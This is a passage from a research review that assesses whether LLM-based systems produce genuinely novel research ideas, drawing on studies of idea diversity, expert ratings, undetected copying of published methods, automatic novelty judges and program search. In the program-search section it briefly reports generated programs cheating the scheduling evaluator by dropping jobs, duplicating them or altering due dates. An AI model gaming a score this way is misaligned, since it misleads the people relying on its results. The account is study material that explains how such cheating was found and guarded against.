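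Chain of Ideas, which builds a literature set by following references back in time and citations forward, was the exception among the strategies. Its ten sets were the most alike, with an average distance of 0.046 between their centres, compared with 0.066 to 0.115 for the other strategies. The strategy with the largest difference between pooled and within-set diversity took a different core paper for each set and added that paper's references. The variety of the ideas therefore depended partly on the variety of the retrieved papers.

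Greater diversity did not clearly improve quality. A language model scored the ideas from 1 to 10, and the averages ranged from 5.72 to 5.91 with retrieval, compared with 5.83 without. Ideas based on papers scored a little higher on significance and lower on feasibility. Average novelty differed little between strategies, but a language model also scored novelty, and such judges are unreliable. This judge used a rubric from *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026), and its scores correlated at only 0.17 with the reference scores on the accompanying benchmark.

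The effect also varied by topic. All five strategies raised diversity and lowered quality in reinforcement learning, but did the opposite in applications to science and cognition. The average over the 15 topics, all of them in machine learning, is therefore a poor guide to what retrieval will do in a given field.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2026 models from the same four families. Averaged over the five strategies, retrieval had raised the diversity of pooled ideas by 0.015 in the 2025 models but lowered it by 0.015 in the 2026 models. Diversity with retrieval hardly changed between the two sets of models, but the newer models' ideas were more diverse without retrieval. Most of the shift came from two families, Qwen and GLM. Retrieval also went from slightly lowering quality to slightly raising it, mainly because the newer models' ideas without retrieval scored worse.

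Retrieval can still broaden the ideas of current models. In tests of three closed models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5), three of the five retrieval strategies raised pooled diversity in every model, by 5% to 27%. The strategy that mixes similarity, technical terms and shared citations lowered it by 18% to 25%, so the choice of strategy mattered more than the presence of papers.

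The ideas still narrowed when the 2026 open-weight models reasoned before answering. Ideas from the same literature set were 17.1% to 24.5% less diverse than ideas without literature. This test compared only titles and core ideas, and four strategies still gave a small gain of 2.5% to 5.9% after pooling. Other developers have built search methods meant to widen exploration, but changing the papers between runs is the simplest remedy these results support.

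### How far agents move from their starting papers

Wang and colleagues had no human ideas for comparison, so their results can't show whether people's ideas would have ranged more widely. Tang and Yang include a human baseline and cover far more of science. They grouped papers that cite the same earlier work into 155 research areas in 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. They then drew 11,520 sets of five seed papers from these areas and gave each system the titles and abstracts.

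The study tested five frameworks for organizing calls to a language model. The simplest, the zero-shot baseline, asks the model once for a novel idea. AIScientist revises its idea over several rounds, and ResearchAgent plans a problem, a method and an experiment in turn. Agent Laboratory simulates a dialogue between a "postdoc" and a "PhD student", and Co-Scientist runs a tournament between hypotheses. Running the frameworks with five language models produced 219,655 usable ideas.

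One of those five models, Gemma-4-31B-IT, also extracted the research question and method from every idea and every human paper, so that differences in format would matter less. Tang and Yang then embedded these extracts and computed several measures. Breadth is the average distance between ideas in the same research area, and they compared it with the breadth of the seed papers. Exploration distance is how far an idea lies from the centre of its five seed papers, and they compared it with the same distance for later papers that cite at least one of the seeds. They also took the most frequent 10% of keywords in each field's papers from the following year and counted how many appeared in the ideas.

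| Source of ideas | Distance from seeds | Breadth | Next-year keywords covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot baseline | 0.265 | 0.546 | 33.1% |
| ResearchAgent | 0.313 | 0.570 | 23.4% |
| AIScientist | 0.320 | 0.548 | 32.8% |
| Co-Scientist | 0.328 | 0.563 | 28.2% |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.382 | 0.541 | 25.0% |
| All AI ideas | 0.322 | 0.554 | 28.5% |
| Human papers | 0.410 | 0.599 | 36.5% |

The AI ideas fell short of the human papers on every measure. They stayed closer to the seeds in all 12 fields and were less spread out in 11. In mathematics, the AI ideas were more spread out by 0.008, which is too little to distinguish from no difference, but they still fell short on keywords.

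All four agent frameworks moved further from the seeds than the zero-shot baseline did. Tang and Yang suggest that searching for more literature helped, because the baseline was the only framework without a search tool. This is doubtful, since they describe a search step in the runs only for AIScientist and Co-Scientist. Agent Laboratory, which moved furthest, worked from the supplied papers and the dialogue.

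Another possible explanation is that its prompts included a request for something "unlike anything seen before" and an instruction to specify which machine learning models and datasets to use. In a field such as cell biology or sociology, the instruction about models and datasets could by itself move a proposal far from its seed papers without making it more inventive.

On average, ideas from Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, were furthest from the seeds (0.337), and ideas from GPT-5.4, the only proprietary model, were closest (0.289). This is a reason to be wary of treating distance as a merit. An idea can be far from its sources because it is original, but also because the model misunderstood them or went off topic.

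The human baseline is also inflated, so the difference between 0.322 and 0.410 probably exaggerates how much further people would move from the same starting point. A later paper may cite a seed for a dataset or in a passing remark and have little to do with the subject of the other four, which places it far from the centre of all five. The researchers behind such a paper did not set out to develop an idea from those five abstracts, as the systems did. They had also read much more and run experiments, and the results may have changed their plans.

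Keyword coverage measures whether the ideas anticipated what became popular, so a system that proposed only unheard-of methods would score badly. The baseline, which stayed closest to its seeds, had the highest coverage of the five frameworks. Coverage might still partly reflect judgement, since good researchers often see where a field is heading. But many of the later papers came out before the models were trained, which gave the models an advantage that the researchers who wrote them lacked. Tang and Yang reasonably argue that the true difference may therefore be larger.

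Their fourth measure estimates an idea's impact from the citations of the 20 human papers nearest to it. The AI ideas scored 0.387 and the later human papers 0.492. This comparison deserves little weight because the estimate correlated only weakly (about 0.16) with the citations human papers actually received. The overall AI score is also lower than the score of each of the five frameworks, which is hard to explain if it is an average of them.

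### The kinds of idea that models propose

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* sorts ideas by the gap they address and the kind of contribution they make, which distances don't show. The researchers started from 11,683 published papers, about half from machine learning conferences and half from the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they reconstructed a set of earlier works, usually four to eight, that had probably shaped its central idea. They gave the titles and abstracts of these earlier works to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for a new idea. The models did no searching themselves, so they were in a similar position to a grounded system that has already found the right papers.

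Only 12.1% of the human ideas started from the observation that two lines of work lacked a connection, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% for the models. Synthesis was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and in 22.5% to 38.7% of model ideas. For two of the models, the researchers also reduced each idea to its main verb. "Integrate" accounted for 34.2% of the model ideas and 2.35% of the human ones, while "replace" accounted for 0.92% of the model ideas and 9.13% of the human ones.

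The prompt may have encouraged connecting ideas, because it asked the models to synthesize a research gap from the papers. The researchers therefore tried more neutral wording on two models, and the share of connecting ideas fell somewhat in one and rose in the other. When they replaced the abstracts with summaries that the models had written from the full papers, the share rose from 45.6% to 55.1% in Qwen3-8B and from 48.9% to 52.1% in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Extended reasoning raised it further, to 71.1% in Qwen3-8B. Short inputs and too little reasoning therefore don't fully explain why the models produce so many connecting ideas.

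On the machine learning papers, 58.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas were about connecting separate lines of work, compared with 14.0% of the human ideas. Vagueness alone does not explain this difference. When a language model rated how precisely each idea identified the bottleneck it meant to remove, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher than the human papers.

The set-up favours this result to some extent. Giving a model six abstracts and asking for one idea encourages it to connect them. The human authors never received those abstracts as a set, because the researchers assembled them afterwards from works they knew had led to the finished paper. The human ideas had also passed peer review at selective venues, whereas each model had a single attempt. A fairer comparison would give people the same abstracts and an afternoon, then use whatever they wrote.

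In embedding space, the human ideas lay more evenly among their earlier works than the model ideas did, which tended to sit close to a few of them. So the models talked more about connecting the literature but drew on less of it. This agrees with the attribution scores of Wang and colleagues, in which one or two papers out of eight usually had the most influence on the whole idea. The agreement matters because the embedding comparison uses finished texts, while the attribution scores track the model's own probabilities.

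However, the labels describe an idea's type and don't show whether its components are new. An idea that integrates two methods may need an unpublished component to combine them.

### What embedding distance misses

Both large studies use embeddings to measure diversity and distance. An embedding depends on a text's subject, purpose and wording as well as the mechanism it describes, so it takes testing to know whether the distance between two embeddings reflects a difference in method.

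Yang, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *StructSim*, tested whether similarity measures agree with human judgments on product design problems, such as a measuring cup for blind people. A language model generated the ideas without retrieved documents. Twelve people with engineering experience judged which of two variants of an idea was more similar to the original. Standard embeddings of the full text agreed with the majority in 51% to 52% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. A measure that first splits each idea into purposes, mechanisms and implementations agreed in 87%.

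Embeddings picked the right variant 94% of the time when both variants differed from the original in their implementation and only one kept its core mechanism, but only 5% of the time when both kept the core mechanism and differed in a supporting part. Embeddings can therefore detect when an idea works on a different principle, but are nearly useless for judging a change to a supporting part.

That is a serious weakness here, because extrapolation requires only one new part. A proposal to use the modified due date rule would read almost exactly like one to use the earliest due date rule, and their embeddings would probably be close.

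Yang and colleagues also used embeddings to pick the ideas furthest from an existing collection. The engineers rated these 2.12 out of 5 for novelty on average, compared with 3.37 for the ideas picked with the structural measure. So maximizing embedding distance is a bad way to find novel ideas, at least in product design.

Evidence from research ideas points in the same direction, though less dramatically. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Ideation Space*, took 93 research ideas with expert novelty scores and calculated how far each was from the most similar existing paper. The correlation between this distance and the experts' scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.33, depending on the embedding model, so distance accounted for at most about 11% of the variation in the scores. Part of the reason is that experts disagree about novelty, which limits how well any measure can match their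 scores. Embedding each idea's problem, method and findings separately raised the correlation slightly, to 0.37.

These tests weaken the findings based on small differences in breadth, such as 0.554 against 0.599, which could reflect supporting details or subject matter as easily as methods. The evidence that models rely on a few papers and tend to connect them is more reliable, because it comes from attribution scores and labels for types of idea, which don't use embeddings.

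### New to the prompt or new to the literature

Tang and Yang also came closer to counting components by having a language model check whether each idea contained a research question or a method that was absent from the abstracts of its five seed papers. Only 10.5% of ideas had a new question, but 90.4% had a new method. The second figure is weak evidence that these systems do more than recombine, because a method absent from five abstracts may still be in print elsewhere.

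The examples suggest that the generated ideas usually recombine existing methods. Given five papers on learning from graphs, the zero-shot baseline proposed PolyWalker, which processes one seed paper's random walks with another's polynomial attention. AIScientist proposed processing the walks with selective state-space models, an established family of sequence models. ResearchAgent combined local message passing, random walks, polynomial attention and a matrix of relations between labels. Any of these might be a sensible project, and the combination may be unpublished, but each named part was already known.

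Most of the evidence also comes from fairly small models that were given little text about each paper. The open-weight models in both large studies had between 8 and 35 billion parameters, and GPT-5.4 accounted for only about 1% of the runs in Tang and Yang. Nearly all the inputs were titles and abstracts. An abstract usually describes what a method achieves and roughly how, but omits the details needed to find and replace the method's weak point. The experiment with summaries of full papers is some evidence that more text would not help, but it involved only two models, which worked from their own summaries rather than the papers themselves.

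Averages over tens of thousands of ideas are a good way to test whether grounded systems *mostly* recombine, and they support that claim, but they are much less suited to finding exceptions. If one in a thousand of Wang and colleagues' 37,500 grounded ideas contained a new component, there would be 37 or 38 such ideas, and none of the averages would visibly change. Nobody would know which ideas they were, because a component counts as new only if it works, and neither team carried out any of the ideas.

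## Whether ideas judged novel are novel: expert ratings, hidden copying and execution

Specialists who read proposals one at a time might find exceptions that don't show up in averages. In the largest such study, from 2024, specialists rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones. Researchers later tested that result by searching for the ideas' sources and carrying the ideas out.

### Blind ratings

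For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing. Forty-nine of them wrote one proposal each and 79 reviewed proposals, with 24 doing both. Every proposal described a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as safety or mathematics. Each human proposal had an AI counterpart on the same topic.

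The AI proposals came from a retrieval-grounded system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It retrieved up to 120 papers per topic from the Semantic Scholar database and scored them for relevance. It then wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, with the titles and abstracts of ten high-scoring papers in the prompt. Removing near-duplicates left only about 200. The model expanded these into full proposals and picked the best in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. One of the researchers also picked a separate group by hand from the same pool. A language model then rewrote all the proposals, human and AI, in one style. In a small test, experts did no better than chance at telling the rewritten proposals apart.

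On a scale from 1 to 10, reviewers gave the human proposals an average of 4.84 for novelty, the AI proposals 5.64 and the hand-picked AI proposals 5.81. The difference between human and AI proposals was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The AI proposals scored slightly lower on feasibility, but this could be due to chance.

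The human baseline was modest, since 37 of the 49 writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick the best and worst ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 71.9% for reviewers of language model papers submitted to the ICLR 2024 conference. Reviewers spent about half an hour on each proposal, so their novelty scores depended heavily on which earlier papers they knew. Because every AI proposal came from the retrieval system, the study can't show whether retrieval helped.

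### Searching for the source

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 AI-generated research documents and told them to assume that each was plagiarized and look for the work it had copied. Thirty-six were new proposals generated with Si and colleagues' code, four were examples published in Si and colleagues' 2024 study, and ten were papers by the AI Scientist, a system that also runs experiments and writes them up. The experts scored each document's similarity to earlier work on a scale from 1 to 5.

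| Score | Meaning | Documents | Confirmed by the source's authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | One-to-one match with methods in one or two papers | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | Much of the method mixed from two or three papers | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Decent similarity, but no exact match | 16 | – |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance | 14 | – |
| 1 | Completely original | 2 | – |

In a one-to-one match, every step of the proposed method has a counterpart in the source, even if no sentence is the same. One of the examples published in 2024, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposed a way to estimate how unsure a language model is of its answers. Its "resonance graph" was the weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of items is linked, from a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues. The other steps matched too, and Lin and colleagues confirmed the match. The expert reviewers in the 2024 study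 had not noticed it.

Gupta and Pruthi sent every score of 4 or 5 to the researchers whose work had supposedly been copied. Those who replied left 12 scores at 4 or 5 and lowered six, a third of those they checked, which suggests that experts who are told to presume copying see too much of it. The 12 remaining scores give the headline figure of 24% of the 50 documents, which rises to 36% if the claims that nobody answered are included. The study also has no human comparison group. If the same experts had looked for copying in the 49 human proposals, they would probably have found some old methods there too.

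"Plagiarism" is also a stronger word than the evidence supports, since a model can arrive at a published method by reading it in the prompt, recalling it from training, or working it out independently. The experts' comparison can't show which of these happened, but in all three cases the method is not historically new.

The 76% of documents outside the 24% figure may not have contained anything new. A score of 5 means that the whole method was already in print, so nothing was recombined. A score of 4 means that the method recombined a few sources, but a method assembled from ten papers might get a 3 or a 2. Only two documents received a 1.

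### Why the checks missed it

All the proposals that scored 5 had already passed an automatic plagiarism check. In Si and colleagues' system, a language model writes search queries, collects up to 100 papers, and compares each proposal with the ten closest. It discards about 1% of proposals.

To find where copy detection fails, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 known papers. When given a disguised version together with its source, GPT-4o recognized the copy 89.0% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.8%. When the models had to search for the source, the rates fell to 68.5% and 51.3%. In a smaller test on 36 disguised papers, Turnitin, a commercial text-matching service, and OpenScholar, an academic search system covering 45 million papers, detected none.

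A check has to find the source and then recognize it:

$$P(\text{catch}) = P(\text{find}) \times P(\text{recognize} \mid \text{found})$$

If the models recognize a source equally well however they get it, GPT-4o's searches found the source in about 0.685 / 0.890 = 77% of cases and Claude's in about 58%. In the other cases, the model compared the proposal with the wrong papers, found no overlap and wrongly passed it as novel.

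The chance that an idea is new after passing an automatic novelty check depends on how many of the ideas checked are old. Suppose a check catches 68.5% of old ideas and never rejects a new one. If half of the ideas are old, about 24% of those that pass are old, and this rises to about 74% if 90% of the ideas are old. The check is thus least informative for a system that mostly repeats existing work, where people need it most.

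A single earlier paper is enough to prove that a method is old, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the method is new, because the precedent may be in another field, use different terms, or be in a journal that the database doesn't cover. Human experts have the same problem, as the history of the modified due date rule shows. In practice, "new" can only mean that people who know the field searched hard and found no precedent.

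### Carrying the ideas out

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from their 2024 study. People had written 19 of the ideas and the AI system had written 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours implementing the idea and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as datasets and baselines but not the proposed method. A panel of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

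| Score (1–10) | Human: before | Human: after | Change | AI: before | AI: after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas fell significantly further than the human ones on all four scores. Part of their fall in effectiveness may be due to chance. The AI ideas in this sample started at 6.00, above the average of about 5.5 for AI ideas in the 2024 study, and ideas that start above their group's average tend to score lower when new reviewers rate them. This effect matters less for novelty, where both groups started close to their averages.

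The fall in effectiveness scores is easy to explain, because reviewers in 2024 had to guess whether a method would work and many assumed that it would, whereas the new reviewers had results. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because the methods had not changed. The new reviewers had a full paper and code and spent about 50 minutes instead of 30, so most likely the earlier scores partly reflected how the proposals read. After execution, the human ideas were ahead on novelty by 0.17 points, which is well within chance for 43 projects. The follow-up therefore removes the evidence that the AI ideas were more novel, but it isn't evidence that they were less novel.

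A method can be new even if it fails. But a new component counts as extrapolation only if it works, so a low effectiveness score weakens the case that these proposals contained new methods. These were short prompting projects, and the ideas came from a model that is now more than two years old, so the size of the gap may be different for current systems.

### Automatic judges in 2026

Expert reviews are slow and expensive, so most systems that generate ideas use a language model to judge novelty. The more careful ones compare each idea with published papers. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, 2025) describes a typical example, which filters papers by embedding, uses a language model to re-rank them by how well they match particular facets of the idea, and shows the judge examples labelled by experts.

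Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested seven existing novelty checks and one of their own. To get ideas that were certainly old, they had a model rewrite ICML conference papers as proposals, each in four increasingly disguised versions. The papers had all appeared after the judge's training data ended. Each of the 380 usable versions came with a pool of up to 20 papers. A check should reject a proposal when its source paper is in the pool and pass it when the source is removed.

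To measure false alarms, Liu and colleagues also needed ideas that were plausibly new. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 100 ideas from the abstract of each of 30 recent papers. A second model then compared each idea with the eight closest earlier papers and the eight closest later ones. For 407 of the 3,000 ideas, it found at least one of the idea's contributions in the later papers and none in the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues used 400 of these.

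| Check | Disguises rejected, source present (of 380) | Disguises rejected, source removed (of 380) | Later-realized ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter of Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist, first version | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| Chain of Ideas | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw (compares words) | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov (their own) | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The filter that had discarded about 1% of proposals in 2025 rejected almost every proposal when Liu and colleagues ran it. They used a newer model and gave the filter a small pool of closely related papers to compare against, and either change could explain the reversal. The verdict of such a filter therefore depends as much on its set-up as on the idea.

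ClaimNov judges an idea claim by claim. It splits a proposal into two or three claims about the problem, method, resources or results, retrieves similar claims from the pool, and rates from 0 to 1 how fully each one covers the proposal's claim. The ratings, sorted from highest to lowest as $e_1, e_2, \dots, e_k$, give a coverage score:

$$a = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} 0.5^{\,i-1} e_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} 0.5^{\,i-1}}$$

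If one paper scores 1 for fully covering a claim and nine others score 0.25 each for sharing only its topic, the coverage is about 0.63. The claim then gets 0.37 for novelty, even though one full precedent is enough to make it old. The proposal's overall score also weights claims about the problem twice as heavily as claims about the method. The score is therefore a poor measure of whether a method is new, although a stronger model limits the effect of these flaws by making the final decision after seeing the individual matches.

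The 97% catch rate is also a best case, because the researchers had put the source among at most 20 papers. The experiment tests the ability to recognize the source, which was already the easier part of the task in 2025, and hardly tests the ability to find it.

ClaimNov did much worse at tracing a single borrowed component, the task that matters most for telling recombination from extrapolation. Liu and colleagues had a model add the main contribution of a known paper to each of 100 of the later-realized ideas. ClaimNov correctly passed 91 of them but ranked the added paper first in only 25. A plain keyword search ranked it first in 74.

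The 407 later-realized ideas suggest that about 14% of ideas generated from a single abstract contained something that researchers published only later. However, a language model did the labelling, and eight papers are a tiny part of the earlier literature, so many of these contributions may have had precedents elsewhere. They are better seen as candidates for specialists to examine.

### How unstable the verdicts are

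Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI as judges. They used only clear cases from the submissions to ICLR 2026. A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and its ratings were in the top tenth of its area. The less novel papers met the opposite conditions. A second test compared the novel papers with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written in one attempt without any literature.

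Small changes in wording had large effects on the judge's verdicts. One prompt stated that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, then asked which was which. Another omitted that statement and asked which idea was novel. On pairs that included a generated idea, the omission cut GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points and changed its verdict on 55.8% of pairs. The changed verdicts are evidence of error even if the labels are wrong, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be correct.

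Access to the literature did not reliably help the judges. Five related abstracts helped some judges and made no difference to others. An agent built on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited web searches, scored 0.78 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, which was 0.11 lower than Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts.

Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which retrieval had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and found errors in both directions. One judge had agreed with the reviewers that a combination of two concepts was novel, but after receiving a paper on each concept, it applied an unstated rule that combinations can't be new and dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". Another judge had correctly described an idea as a composition of known components, but called it novel when the retrieved papers didn't contain the whole, because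 it treated five abstracts as the entire literature.

A computer science professor also compared 30 of the pairs without knowing the sources, mostly ones that the strongest judge had got wrong. The professor chose the human idea every time and considered none of the generated ideas novel. The human ideas came from some of the best papers at a leading conference, whereas the 2024 study, which seemed to find the opposite, used ideas that people had up to ten days to produce. The generator also had no papers to draw on, so the result is weak evidence about retrieval-grounded systems.

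Automatic judges can also prefer generated work to the human original. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) studied research questions, which come before any method. They used language models to reconstruct 1,434 questions that 746 recent computer science papers had set out to answer, and asked models to propose five questions from the same background papers. Automatic judges rated the generated questions as highly novel, and favored them even more strongly when shown the originals alongside them. Human experts preferred the originals, and found many of the generated questions narrow or tied to a single source.

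The automatic comparison favours the models by design, because it compares the best of five generated questions with one human question. If all six were equally good and there were no ties, a generated question would rank first five times in six. That makes the judges' preference for generated questions less impressive, but it doesn't explain why the experts disagreed with the judges.

Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, found a similar result for whole ideas. In 10 of 26 pairs, a judge that read only the final text preferred an untested rewrite to the version the researchers had carried out, and retrieval did not prevent this.

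### Comparing ideas with later papers

Another approach, which doesn't rely on opinions, is to give a system only the literature up to some date and check whether its ideas resemble what researchers published afterwards.

Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, did this with 200 ideas in ten areas of AI, all from Llama-3.3-70B. For half of them the model started from a paper published before June 2023 and retrieved others from before that date. For the other half it had only the name of the topic. Jiang compared the ideas with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. An idea matched a paper if their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, and its score was the highest value among its matches of

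$$h = 0.6\,c + 0.4\,v$$

where $c$ is the paper's citation count, rescaled so that the most cited paper gets 1 and the least cited 0, and $v$ is 1 if it appeared at a top conference and 0 otherwise.

With retrieval, 81% of the ideas matched at least one later paper and the average score was 0.297, compared with 42% and 0.119 without retrieval. An automatic judge rated the two groups almost equal in overall quality but rated the ideas generated without retrieval as more novel. Among the ideas generated with retrieval, those the judge rated more novel tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.29).

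A few hugely cited papers push $c$ close to zero for nearly all the others, so the median score with retrieval, 0.403, is only what an idea gets for matching a top-conference paper with a very low relative citation count. The model may also have seen some of the papers it was supposed to anticipate, because its training data ran to December 2023, six months into the test period, an overlap that Jiang calls a safety margin. One of the successes Jiang describes matched IP-Adapter, an image-generation method published in August 2023. Both groups of ideas came from the same model, so the overlap can't easily explain the difference between them, although a related paper in the prompt could have helped the model recall the work that followed it.

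A simpler explanation is that the ideas generated with retrieval stayed close to their starting papers, and researchers kept publishing on the same subjects. Jiang could have tested this by running the starting papers through the matcher. If most of them also matched later work, the 81% match rate would be unimpressive.

The main objection to all such tests, and to keyword coverage, is that they reward predictable ideas by matching them against future papers. An idea that nobody else would have had for ten years scores zero. Jiang calls this "conformity bias" and accepts it in order to measure real trends. The bias also makes the negative correlation ambiguous. Jiang reads the correlation as a sign that judges overrate novel-sounding ideas, but it would also appear if the judges were right and researchers were slow to pursue original ideas. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers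 Study Next?* (2026) tests forecasting more broadly, with 624 episodes across 52 topics, but it is no better at testing originality because it also scores ideas against later papers.

### How many hints a model needs

*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measures how far a model is from a particular idea, using a procedure similar to Twenty Questions. The model writes a multiple-choice question about the target idea and assigns a probability to each answer. A second model, which has been given a summary of the target paper, picks the right answer. An answer with probability $p$ counts as $-\log_2 p$ bits, so less likely answers count for more. The questions continue until the model proposes an idea that a judge accepts as equivalent to the target.

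The total cost $K$ gives a lower bound on the chance that the model would have produced the idea without help:

$$P(\text{accepted idea without hints}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[2^{-K}\big]$$

The reasoning is short. Without a guide, the model picks its own answers at random according to its stated probabilities. If the right answers had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, they cost 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits, and the model picks all three by itself one time in $2^6$, or 64. There may be other routes to the same idea, so the true chance can be higher. (The full cost also includes small charges for retries and for ideas that the judge accepts only some of the time.)

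Wen and colleagues applied this to 87 popular deep learning papers from May to September 2026, after removing any that a model could recall from the title. A proposal passed only if it recovered the paper's central object and its defining mechanism. The median was 69.9 bits for Fable 5.1, the best single model, and 102.4 bits for GLM 5.3, the only model with open weights. Combining three models lowered the median to 55.8 bits.

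One target was SkillNet, a shared library of skills for AI agents. Fable 5 used the first 11.9 bits to locate the field. By 32.8 bits the proposal was a reusable skill library, and by 48.2 bits it was a common hub whose contents a language model checks for quality. The last missing part was an ontology, a scheme of how the skills relate to one another, and the judge accepted the proposal at 64.1 bits.

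A figure of 69.9 bits means the model has a probability of about $10^{-21}$ of producing one particular paper. A given human researcher would also be very unlikely to write that paper independently. The model could still produce some worthwhile idea much more often if many exist. If there were $2^{60}$ worthwhile ideas, each with a probability of $2^{-70}$, it would produce one about once in a thousand attempts. Nobody knows how many worthwhile ideas there are, so the number of bits is useful for ranking models but not for estimating how often they produce good ideas.

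For Opus 5, finding missing keywords accounted for 43.7 of the average 72.2 bits. In the earlier stage, where the model only had to find the right research direction, it needed the first letters of the missing phrase in about a quarter of the keyword searches, and those searches accounted for half of the keyword bits. So the models usually had more trouble thinking of a particular concept than building on it once they had it.

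The models did not search the literature in this experiment. A retrieval-grounded system might get some of those bits from the papers it retrieves, but finding the missing concept in an abstract would only make it better at recombination.

Priced Guidance partly answers the objection about predictable ideas because it measures how much guidance a model needs to recover each target, whereas HindSight only records a match. Predictable papers need little guidance and surprising ones need more, so researchers could look separately at what models do with the surprising ones. However, a paper can be hard to recover without being original. The one paper whose research direction no model recovered was the technical report on Kimi K3, a large language model, and Wen and colleagues attribute this to the number of techniques it combines. Any target may itself be a recombination, however much guidance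 it requires. Skill libraries, shared hubs and ontologies all existed before SkillNet, so recovering it shows that a model can reach a publishable idea, but not that it can invent a component.

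## Program search, and whether the heuristics it finds are new

A proposal can look original and still fail, and testing it by hand is slow. In the follow-up study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, testing each idea took a researcher about 100 hours. Program search automates the test because each candidate is a program that a computer can run and score. Running the program shows whether it works as a whole, but doesn't show which component is responsible or whether that component is new.

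### The loop

The best-known early system is FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in December 2023. Çetinkaya and colleagues built a smaller version to look for scheduling rules that minimize total tardiness on one machine. A person first writes a starting rule, such as earliest due date (EDD) or modified due date (MDD), and an evaluator that scores any rule. The system then repeats five steps:

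1. Propose: the model receives two of the better programs so far, with a short description of the problem, and writes a new one.
2. Run: the computer applies the new program to 10,000 problems of 25 jobs each.
3. Score: the evaluator calculates the average total tardiness.
4. Select: valid programs go into a database with ten separate groups, called islands. Every four hours the system clears the weaker five and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island, so that good programs spread without taking over at once.
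5. Revise: the system draws two programs from a randomly chosen island for the next prompt.

The model's parameters never change, so whatever the system learns is stored in the database. Çetinkaya and colleagues ran about 10,000 rounds on one graphics processor in three days. FunSearch itself needed millions of samples, but Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* that later systems need only hundreds. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, extended the loop from single functions to longer programs and found a better way to multiply 4×4 matrices. Other systems also store a short description of the idea behind each program, and some search over principles instead of code.

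Neither FunSearch nor AlphaEvolve searches the literature. The model draws on its training, the starting code and its own earlier programs. Including those earlier programs in the prompt weakens the sceptical argument, because nobody has published them. The loop can also reach programs that the model would almost never write in one attempt. Suppose a new method needs five changes, and the model has a 1 in 100 chance of making each. Its chance of making all five in one attempt is 1 in $100^5$, or 1 in ten billion. If the loop keeps each change as it appears, it needs about 100 attempts per change, or 500 in total. This works only if every intermediate program scores well enough to be kept, so it doesn't help with a component that is useless until three others are in place.

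The loop also rewards anything that raises the score, including cheating. In early trials by Çetinkaya and colleagues, some programs left out jobs, scheduled jobs twice or changed the due dates. The researchers had to make the input data read-only and add a large penalty for invalid schedules.

Even when a gain is real, the program may be a better-tuned version of a known method, a new combination of known components, or a method with a new component. Only the last is extrapolation, and the score doesn't show which of the three it is. Sun, Ye and colleagues (2025) give an example of the first in *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*. On one family of logic problems, they cut a leading solver's average time from 2,230 seconds to 496 just by switching off one existing option. These averages count each unsolved problem as twice the time limit.

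### Adding web research

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research*, combined program search with retrieval. Each round of their system, DeepEvolve, passes through six modules:

1. Plan: a model writes five to ten search queries, based on the current program and its history.
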